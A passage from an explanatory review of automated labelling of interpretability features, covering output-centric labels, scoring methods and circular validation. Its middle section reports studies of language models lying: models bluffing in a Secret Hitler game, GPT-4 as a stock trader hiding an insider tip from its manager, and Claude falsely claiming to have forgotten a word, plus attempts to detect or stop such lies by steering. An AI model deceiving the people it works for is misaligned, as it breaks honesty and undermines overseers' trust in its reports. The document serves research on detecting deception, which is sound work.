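1. The software takes the feature's strongest activations and finds the token at each peak.
2. It makes a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the peaks.
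3. It adds the tokens that the feature most directly promotes.
4. The explainer looks for a pattern. If the tokens after the peaks have one, the explainer answers with "say" and the pattern.

The prompt also gives examples of short answers and of padding to avoid, such as "tokens related to the word". The software then tidies the result.

The promoted tokens didn't help with "say 8", but they determined the label for feature 5943 at layer 21. OpenAI's method had described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, so the new label is "cities". This label describes the feature's effect on the output, but without the word "say" it looks like a description of what activates the feature. On Neuronpedia, feature 4 at layer 24 of Gemma-3-12B is labeled "categories and types" by another method that includes promoted tokens. Readers can't tell from the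 label whether the feature is active on categories or makes the model write about them.

The tokens after the peaks can also mislead. A feature that only recognised the first half of "Hong Kong" would have "Kong" after every peak, so it could get the label "say Kong" even if it didn't make that word more likely. Lin acknowledges that the method misses patterns in longer texts. This is partly because the explainer receives lists of tokens instead of their full context.

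The choice of label changes how people read a circuit diagram, even though its connections stay the same. In a hypothetical attribution graph for "The capital of Texas is", feature 5943 feeds into the answer "Austin". A reader would probably skip the feature under its older label, but would see it as a step towards the answer if it were labelled "cities". But anyone who took "cities" to describe what activates the feature might conclude that the model had recognised a city in the prompt, which doesn't name one.

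Neuronpedia's default labelling method for Gemma-2-2B changes at layer 16, which is also where "say" labels start to appear. The labels may start there because of the change in method rather than because the model starts choosing its next word at that layer.

### Reading an effect from the weights

Software can calculate a feature's promoted tokens from the model's weights, without running any text. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply this step to the feature's own direction and call the method VocabProj:

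$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains one number per token. For example, without the rescaling, a feature with the direction (2, 1) would give 3 for "Paris" with the row (1, 1), 2.5 for "Rome" with the row (1, 0.5), and −1 for "if" with the row (−1, 1). The feature therefore promotes the two cities and suppresses "if".

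The calculation ignores the layers between the feature and the output. Labels made this way described a feature's effects on the output less well in early layers, which have more layers after them, and gradually improved in later ones.

Every feature has a list of most-promoted tokens, including features with no coherent effect. In Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the proposed sign of a coherent effect is high kurtosis, a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

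$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{w_i-\bar w}{s}\right)^4$$

where $\bar w$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ token values. If a neuron gives 10 tokens out of 1,000 a value of 1 and the others 0, the kurtosis is about 98. If it gives half of them 1 and half 0, the kurtosis is 1. The method, ROTATE, uses this statistic to separate a neuron's weights into clearer parts. High kurtosis shows that an effect is concentrated on a few tokens, but a person or a model still has to judge whether those tokens share a meaning.

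Researchers can also measure a feature's effect on the output by steering, instead of calculating it. In a method called TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then run it on the same passages with the feature held at a high value. They average the change in each token's logit and give the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. This measurement includes effects that pass through later layers, but it may depend on the passages and on how high the researchers set the feature.

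### Testing triggers and effects separately

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, but raising its activation makes the model write about war. The feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact alone would suggest.

The team tested labels for both kinds of accuracy. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used each label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The team took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average was higher for the first five.

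For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeat this with two randomly chosen features, producing three sets of 12 short texts. A judge model reads the label and picks the set that matches it, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The researchers adjust each feature's strength until it changes the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount, because otherwise a powerful feature could be easier to identify than a weak one.

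The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and then the output test. Some SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and others read the output of a single MLP layer.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma-2-2B, residual SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1-8B, residual SAEs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
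| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Promoted tokens (VocabProj) | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Steering (TokenChange) | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, as joined labels | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

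For the SAEs, the labels in the first row come from Neuronpedia. On Gemma's MLP features, these labels passed the output test 35.1% of the time (margin of error 2.1 points), which is no better than guessing a feature's effect. Labels based on all three kinds of evidence passed almost 50% of the time. On Gemma's residual features, labels from a single prompt scored 10 points higher than Neuronpedia's on the input test and almost 16 points higher on the output test.

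The input scores for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. An SAE feature often has zero activation on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so even a useless label would pass about half the time.

Labels based on output evidence also did not always beat ordinary labels, which are written from activating examples, on the output test. On Llama's SAE features, the ordinary labels scored 71.8%, well above VocabProj and level with TokenChange, even though both methods beat activating examples for every model and feature type according to the paper's summary. On the neurons, VocabProj alone did slightly better than either combination.

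Joining three finished labels worked best on the output test for all three groups of SAE features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that short descriptions are easier for the judge to match. A joined label may also do well because it has three chances to mention the right concept, and its wrong parts probably won't count much against it when the judge only has to pick one of three sets.

The team also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 Gemma features. It judged 41% of the pairs to be similar and 13% to have no clear connection. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, as with the "war" feature. In the remaining 23%, the output label seemed more general. The paper's example doesn't make this obvious, since the input label is about bird species and wildlife activities and the output label is about birdwatching.

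Output evidence can also provide labels for "dead" features, which are never active in a database's text sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that were dead in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from their promoted tokens and output labels. These prompts activated 576 of the features. In 423 cases, the prompt was only the start-of-text token and one other token. Ordinary text rarely looks like that, so the experiment shows that these features can be active but not that they matter in normal use.

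The researchers warn that the output test is noisy and that their methods depend on the explainer's prompt. Features that have no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks a token's position, are also hard to describe by the tokens they promote.

### Delphi's intervention score

Delphi's intervention score tests a label's claim about an effect without asking a judge to choose between features. A scorer model reads text that the model wrote with the feature raised, and the software records how probable the label is as a description of it. The software then does the same with text the model wrote normally. The score is the average difference:

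$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

where $z$ is the label. If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.001 after the normal text, the difference is $\ln 20$, or about 3. A label that is just as likely after either text gets zero.

Raising a feature far enough can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which would be very easy to describe. Paulo and his colleagues at EleutherAI therefore compare scores only at a fixed strength. They measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $p$ and its steered ones $q$, averaged over prompts:

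$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

If a model gives two words a 50% chance each, changing the probabilities to 80% and 20% produces a divergence of about 0.22, and changing them to 99% and 1% produces about 1.6.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. An explainer would have to work out much of what the model had computed up to that point to predict where the feature is active, but it could describe the effect from the steered text alone, which keeps mentioning reputation.

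Across the SAE features tested at that layer, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, and many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that a label could describe. A low fuzzing score is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless. The result doesn't show that a label that describes a feature's triggers well is usually wrong about its effects, because the two scores came from different labels, one written from activating examples and the other from steered text.

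The scores also passed two null tests. Labels for the trained SAE scored differently from labels for a randomly initialised one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The published comparison covers only one late layer, where features with a clear effect on the output may be more common than in other layers.

### One neuron, two facts and the name "John"

Labels written from activating examples can make a neuron seem to have several unrelated functions when its effect is always the same. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, describe neuron 2760 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label describes when it is active and doesn't include the name "John".

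The label comes from Transluce, a research group that labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in this model. It generated several labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. In the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Transluce's labels had the highest input score of any method on these neurons, at 89.8%, but they scored only 39% on the output test, a little better than guessing. This is partly because steering a single neuron has a small effect that is hard to identify, and no method scored above 46% on the output test for these neurons.

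The John neuron also shows how easily a person could misread a neuron's effect from its weights. A neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$, to the residual stream. In Llama, the activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be negative. The John neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of $\mathbf{w}$. It usually promotes "John" because $\mathbf{w}$ suppresses it, and a list of the tokens that $\mathbf{w}$ promotes would describe the opposite of the neuron's usual effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give their explainer both the promoted and the suppressed tokens, but they acknowledge that they don't distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones.

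Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives an estimate of a neuron's usual effect, including its effect through later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy values that distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

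Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Both results suggest that a short label could describe many neurons' effects, even when the inputs that trigger them seem unrelated. But the 1% figure depends on what the J-lens can detect and on when two concepts count as unrelated. That second judgement also affects Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons have one main function.

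Even an accurate label for a neuron's effect may not help someone change what a model knows. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Switching off the John neuron might therefore leave the model able to name both the password tool and the evangelist.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using their top-activating passages, automated labels and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Because the selection used evidence about both what activates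 a neuron and what effects it has, these results don't show that the automated labels alone would have been enough.

A label that accurately describes what triggers a feature may be all a researcher needs for detection, but it can still be a poor guide to intervention. For example, researchers have steered features labeled as being about deception and not seen the change they expected.

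## Deception labels used as evidence about lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels on language models that were lying to win a game. They searched the labels for words about deception, then checked whether the matching features were active during lies and whether steering them could stop the lies. Most of the features they checked in Gemma were inactive during lies, and steering more than 100 features in Llama almost never made the model honest.

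### A game that rewards lying

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model receives a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and writes one speech in the sixth. The model plays the leader of the Fascist team, who wins immediately if elected president. Two other players have just asked it whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying but state that nobody enforces the ban. Another version replaces the political teams with Snails and Slugs.

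All 38 models lied about their team at least once. Most had only 2 to 30 trials each, so the result shows that they can lie in this setting but doesn't measure how often they do. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, and a model with a true rate of 20% would lie at least once in ten trials 89% of the time. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly, so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the lying was spontaneous. The game is useful for testing labels because a statement such as "I am a Snail" is plainly true or false.

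### Silent features and failed steering

For Gemma, the team searched the Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only feature 5665, with a label about secrecy, was reliably active. But the whole game is about secret roles, and the paper does not compare the lies with honest speeches, so the feature may be just as active when the model tells the truth.

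Some of the lies came from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had used an insider tip. Gemma only read these lies, so a feature that activates whenever Gemma itself lies might not activate on them.

The steering tests used Llama 3.3 70B and a Goodfire dashboard with settings from −1 to +1 for each feature. As leader of the Slugs, Llama kept claiming to be a Snail when the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. Adjusting the feature "bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop Llama from mentioning bananas.

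The banana result shows that the dashboard can work, but the banana test is easier. It checks whether a topic disappears from the text, while the deception test checks whether a statement about Llama's role becomes true. A closer equivalent to the banana test would check whether changing a deception feature stops Llama from talking about deception. The change might do that without making Llama any more honest.

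An appendix lists three exceptions. Turning three features down together occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the text. Raising a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, but nobody searching for deception would have found it. Raising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't, so at least one deception label did lead to a feature with some influence on lying.

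### Why the features might have failed

The labels may be wrong. The paper doesn't report testing whether the features activate on ordinary passages about betrayal. The game's full prompt contains the word "deception" several times, so if the "deception and betrayal" feature didn't activate there, its label is doubtful. But the label could still be accurate if the team looked only at the speeches, and the paper doesn't specify which tokens they examined.

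A deception label can also be accurate for text that discusses deception but wrong for acts of deceiving. Explainers mostly receive ordinary web text, in which writers describe other people's lies. An honest Snail would also say "I am a Snail", so the words themselves contain no sign of deception. The sentence is a lie because it doesn't match the role that the model was given earlier. A feature could respond to every news report about fraud without ever responding to that mismatch. This would explain both the silent features and the banana contrast, but other explanations would too.

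The two kinds of feature can overlap. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, setting a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie to the user. In another test, Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts or dilemmas among those active just before its answer. Raising that feature made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. A search for "deception" would probably have missed this feature.

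Another possibility is that the SAE has no feature for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception classifiers that use Gemma-2-27B's activations with classifiers that use SAE features from the same layer. That SAE's features largely preserved the information needed to detect deception, although they didn't clearly improve detection. But a classifier can combine weak clues from many features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature represents lying.

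If lying depends on many features, steering one at a time would have little effect. Suppose ten features each add 0.5 to Llama's preference $d$ for answering "Snail" over "Slug", and the probability of the lie is

$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

With all ten features, $d$ is 5 and Llama lies 99.3% of the time. Removing one lowers this to 98.9%, a difference too small to notice in a few trials. Removing all ten lowers it to 50%. The occasional success with three features at once fits this explanation, but the damaged text makes it weak evidence. DeLeeuw and colleagues themselves suggest that lying might be so closely tied to playing the game that no feature could stop the lying without also breaking the model's ability to play.

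The steering may also have been too weak. Extreme settings made the text incoherent for some features, so the dashboard could disturb the model, but the same setting can be strong for one feature and weak for another. The paper describes −1 as complete suppression. If that means setting the feature to zero, it would have no effect on a feature that was already silent. The named silent features are in Gemma and the steered ones are in Llama, so readers can't tell whether the steered features were active before steering.

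Finally, a bluff in a game may not be the kind of deception the labels describe. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that when a prompt assigns a character a goal, the resulting lies don't show that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. The model's internal processing when it follows the rules of a bluffing game might have little in common with its processing when it betrays someone.

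The study can't separate these explanations, and several may be true at once. It also doesn't report the number of trials for each steering setting. If a feature cut the lying rate to 50% and the team tried it three times, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three speeches were lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no computing budget and call their findings preliminary. Still, their results show that searching for deception labels did not reliably find features that could detect or stop lying in this game.

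### Separating responses without labels

The same paper reports more success with features chosen without regard to their labels. The team gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't execute it, or refused. They then ranked features by the difference between their average activations on trades and refusals:

$$\left|\,\bar a_{\text{trade}} - \bar a_{\text{refuse}}\,\right|$$

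In plots of the activations, the trades and refusals formed separate clusters, both for an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for one on the 70-billion-parameter model. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activations can help assess risk where labelled deception features fail.

But this task compares trading with refusing, not lying with honesty. A model that openly makes an illegal trade hasn't deceived anyone. The top features for the smaller model also have labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so the clusters may partly reflect whether the text contains a trade order. And with about 65,000 features, around 65 would pass a significance test at the 0.1% level even if none differed. A fair comparison would use labelled and unlabelled features on the same lies and test both on new prompts.

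### Deception labels and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) base a much larger conclusion on deception labels. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about any direct subjective experience. The models reported having one in 66% to 100% of trials. With three control prompts that did not tell them to focus on themselves, most of the models almost never did, though Claude Opus 4 often did.

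To test whether such reports were role-play, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's features. They chose features with labels about deception and role-play, and steered two to four of them together in each trial. They gave Llama the self-referential prompt and asked whether it was conscious. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up.

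Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, turning up the role-play and deception features should have made them more common. Since the claims became rarer, they suggest that the models may be role-playing their denials instead. This follows only if the labels correctly describe the features' effects, so that turning the features down makes Llama more honest. If the features instead control how closely Llama sticks to its trained persona as an AI assistant, the percentages are not evidence about honesty.

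One label, "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", is hard to accept as a description of what raising the feature does. If that description were right, raising the feature should make Llama hide that it is an AI. But in the experiment, raising it made Llama more likely to deny being conscious, and the denials printed in the paper mostly describe Llama as a program or a machine.

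Berg and colleagues also steered a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It has the same label, model and provider as the feature that was steered in the Snails and Slugs game without stopping Llama's lies. If turning that feature down made Llama honest, Llama should have lied less in the game too. The game used a more extreme setting and a different kind of prompt, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they are a good reason not to call the feature a control for honesty.

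The researchers ran several checks of their own:

| Measure | Features turned down | Features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness, self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims of experience, three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of responses (1 to 5) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias of responses (1 to 5) | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The best support for the labels comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama was more truthful in 28 of 29 categories with the features turned down than with them turned up. However, Berg and colleagues did not compare either version with an unsteered model or with a model steered by randomly chosen features. Turning up almost any feature far enough could make answers less accurate. A model that learned the wrong answer can also repeat a misconception without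 lying.

The control prompts show that turning the features down doesn't just make Llama say yes to everything. But if Llama were hiding a standing belief that it is conscious, one might expect it to admit this after other prompts too. Berg and colleagues could reply that any experience arises only while Llama is attending to itself, which would fit the data equally well.

The ratings in the table's last two rows come from a test of whether steering simply undoes safety training. If it did, turning the features down should have produced more forbidden content, but it didn't. Still, toxicity was one point higher with the features turned up, so the features seem to affect more than honesty.

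Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, object that the steering may have changed what Llama believes about itself instead of stopping it from lying. They trained classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether it takes a statement to be true, and tested eight Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. The main results come from plain yes-or-no questions without the self-referential prompt, so the result could still differ under Berg and colleagues' conditions.

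Other writers have treated the labels as established fact. The Live Science headline *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious* describes a few features with deception labels as AI's ability to lie. The LessWrong essay *Claude and performative uncertainty* describes "the machinery of deception" as turned off, and its argument about how Anthropic trains Claude assumes that the Llama result would carry over. The essay acknowledges that nobody has steered these features in Claude and recommends the experiment.

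### Checks to run before trusting a deception label

Researchers first need honest and deceptive cases that are otherwise alike. In the Snails and Slugs game, a model could claim to be a Snail once when it is one and once when it is the leader of the Slugs. The researchers would also have to swap the animals' roles, because a feature that responds to the word "Slug" in the instructions could otherwise be mistaken for one that detects deception. Kaiser and Enderby built part of their training data in a similar way, by asking questions with known answers and telling the model always to answer "Yes" or always "No", so that its answer did not depend on the truth. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained simple classifiers on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings.

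A reasonable comparison between responses can still select the wrong features. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, selects features by comparing responses that conceal something with responses that confess it. The feature with the smallest p-value in its published subset seems to track generic descriptions of being an AI. Shkolnikov proposes another control, which compares falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that don't. For example, a model that made an illegal trade protects its gains by denying it, but a model that made no such trade gains nothing by confessing to one. If the model is equally likely to state either falsehood, it may be inaccurate rather than lying.

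Studies should then report how often each selected feature is active on lies and on honest statements, including features that never activate. A feature active on 90% of both is useless for detection, even if its label fits well. A feature active on 20% of lies and 1% of honest statements misses most lies, but its activity is evidence of lying. Studies should also report features with unrelated labels if they distinguish lies from honest statements.

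Steering experiments need a comparison with random features. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret and counted withholding it as deception, though the model was only following instructions when it did so. They followed connections in attribution graphs to features about concealment and kept 112 whose steering changed the outcome. Lowering two of these, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Lowering other pairs of frequent features from the same collection did so 45.8% of the time on average.

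Without that comparison, a success rate of 45.8% might have looked like strong evidence for any pair. But Lim and colleagues drew the controls from features they had already selected for changing the outcome, so the controls can't show how often unrelated features would change it too. Raising the ten most frequent features also made the model reveal half of the words it had withheld, whereas raising features that control secrecy should have the opposite effect.

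The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. If $N$ random groups go through the same test and $k$ of them have at least as large an effect as the chosen features, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With 100 random groups, the p-value can't be lower than about 0.01. Lim and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 with 100 groups, which would require an additional assumption about how the random results are distributed. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of steering to suppress personal information, argues for controls matched to the SAE's own features. The random features should also disturb the model about as much as the chosen ones, since otherwise the chosen features could have a larger effect just because they disturb it more.

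Researchers should count broken responses separately from honest ones. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), increasing the steering strength from 2.0 to 2.5 further reduced dishonesty, but invalid outcomes rose and the share of honest responses fell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares its steering of Llama-3.1-70B with random steering and finds a large difference, but the estimates are imprecise because the model rarely fabricated anything unprompted. A similar control for Berg and colleagues' experiment would be to turn down random features of similar strength after the self-referential prompt. If Llama still claimed to be conscious about 96% of the time, the deception labels would have contributed nothing to the result.

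## Labels used to train and judge new labelling methods

Researchers now use stored labels to train new labelling systems, to judge them, or both. A wrong deception label can mislead researchers who look it up, and if it ends up in a training set, it can also affect the labels that a new system writes for thousands of other features. Results are less informative when they rest on circular validation, which means testing a label against evidence or judges that are not independent of how the label was made.

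### Four routes to circular validation

Testing a label on the same kind of passages that produced it can miss errors. The usual procedure, as van der Ben and colleagues describe it, uses held-out passages, but these don't help if they leave out the same context as the original passages. For example, a feature might respond to "match" only in articles that mentioned tennis a page earlier. If every passage is only 17 tokens long, none will include that earlier mention, and the label "the word 'match'" will do well on the test even though it leaves out tennis.

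A test can also be circular when one model both writes and scores the labels. In *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling, Llama 3.1 70B is one of three explainers and the only scorer. *DECODE* acknowledges that Llama might favour its own labels, but argues that the risk is smaller because Llama sorts passages instead of rating the labels' quality. This addresses a bias towards Llama's own style, but Llama could still write and read a label in the same unusual way. If it used "financial instruments" to include banknotes, for example, the label would score well while misleading most people.

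Another route is to revise a label until a scorer approves of it, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried to do with its 45 rewordings of one label. If a useless rewording had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 45 would pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90$$

Real attempts are not independent, because they face the same passages, so the true figure would be lower.

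Researchers can train a new explainer on old labels and then judge it by how well it agrees with other old labels. If the old labels tend to be too broad, the new ones will probably be too broad as well, and this will raise the explainer's score.

None of this makes a label wrong. It means that the label might have got a good result even if it were wrong.

### Transluce's neuron labels

Transluce trained both a writer and a judge on machine-written labels. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe how the group labelled every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 each:

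1. GPT-4o mini wrote many candidate labels per neuron, each from 10 to 20 top-activating passages.
2. The team trained a small Llama model to predict activations from randomly chosen candidates.
3. This first scorer picked the best candidates for a new sample of neurons, and the team trained a second scorer on those.
4. The second scorer picked the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and the team trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like them.
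5. The new explainer wrote 25 labels for each neuron in the model, and the second scorer chose one for the database.

Every score compares predicted activations with the neuron's true activations, so the process isn't circular. For one neuron, a vague label about technical words scored 0.04, while a label listing fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Choosing a label by score was clearly better for that neuron than choosing one at random.

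A scorer trained on an explainer's labels may learn a meaning for a phrase that differs from the one people would understand. Suppose the explainer regularly writes "technical terms" for neurons that are active on acronyms. The scorer would learn to predict activity on acronyms whenever the label is "technical terms". The label would score well, but a person reading it would expect the neuron to be active on other words. Choi and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

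A human expert, one of the paper's authors, labelled 100 neurons for comparison with the machine labels and could revise each label using the trained scorer. On fresh passages, the machine labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The team then repeated the scoring with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, which hadn't been trained on these labels. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine label scored higher on 65 neurons, down from 75. The trained scorer may therefore account for part of the machine labels' lead, but not all of it.

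Both comparisons used mostly top-activating passages, so they would rarely expose a label that was wrong about weaker activity. Transluce's interface showed "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The expert also averaged only three attempts per neuron, while the explainer made 25. When the best of 25 attempts is chosen, luck can raise the score somewhat, but apparently not by much, since for 100 neurons, scores on the passages used for choosing differed by an average of only 0.04 from scores on new passages.

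The labels did best on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test. This is better evidence for them because the test used sentences from Gemini, which was not used to make or choose the labels.

### SAEVerbalizer and its reference labels

*SAEVerbalizer* goes further and writes a label without any passages. It adds a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and the model completes the sentence. For each of the chosen prompt tokens, the new activation is

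$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.2, the added direction is a fifth as long as an average activation. The researchers fine-tune only the layers after this point.

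The training labels come from Neuronpedia, where explainers had written them from top-activating passages. Before using them, the researchers manually checked 200 random features from an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 features, the top passages showed no clear pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The labels for the 155 features aren't necessarily wrong, since some of those features may depend on longer contexts or be easier to describe by their output.

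The team then filtered the labels with a Qwen model. The model was given each label with up to 12 marked passages, and it rated how consistent the passages were, how specific the label was, and which passages the label matched. In a stricter second round with up to eight passages, a training label needed at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings and had to match seven in eight passages. A "gold" label needed 5 out of 5 on both ratings. The researchers read 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound.

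However, the filter uses only passages where the feature is active, so an overly broad label such as "the word 'stop'" could pass easily.

The tests use features that the system wasn't trained on. The same Qwen model judges whether each new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version's labels agreed for 52.3% of features that met the training standard, 56.1% of gold features, and 80.5% of gold features near the start of the SAE's list. The same Gemma model without the extra training reached at most 2.5%, so the judge wasn't accepting everything. A control like Chen's shuffled labels would show how much of the agreement comes from guessing common kinds of label.

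These tests use different features from the training data but are not otherwise independent of it. The reference labels come from the same source and passed through the same kind of filter, and the model that did the filtering also does the judging. If a tenth of the reference labels were wrong in a predictable way, a system that had learned the mistakes could score 100%, while one that was always right would score about 90%.

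The judge also accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "describing bad or unpleasant things", while the new system calls it "nasty", the token on which the feature consistently peaks. Counting these as agreement does not show which label is better. The paper acknowledges that agreement does not show that a label is correct and that the new labels may inherit errors.

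Some of the paper's other evidence depends less on the reference labels. When the researchers added two directions together, one for coffee and one for love and enthusiasm, the system wrote "love of coffee". The published cases are selected, but they suggest that the system uses the directions instead of just producing typical labels. Training on only 1,500 labels raised agreement on the first test set from 1.6% to 36.4%, so the model may mostly be learning to report something it could already represent. In that case, one wrong training label would do little damage, but an error shared by thousands of training labels could appear in most of the new labels.

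Because of the filtering, the system is trained and scored only on features with clear patterns. Anyone can use it on other features, but the tests don't measure how well it labels them. The prompt assumes that each feature represents a concept, so a feature like the 155 in the manual check would probably get a short, confident label too.

### Qwen and Mistral test each other's labels

Researchers can stop a model from marking its own work by giving its labels to a different model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing one direction that dominates a model's activations. A Qwen model writes labels and a Mistral model tests them, and then the two swap roles. The score is the probability that an active passage ranks above an inactive one. The table gives the change in that score for each SAE's 100 most important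 features, in four of the eight models studied:

| Model | Random negatives, Qwen writes | Random negatives, Mistral writes | Close negatives, Qwen writes | Close negatives, Mistral writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
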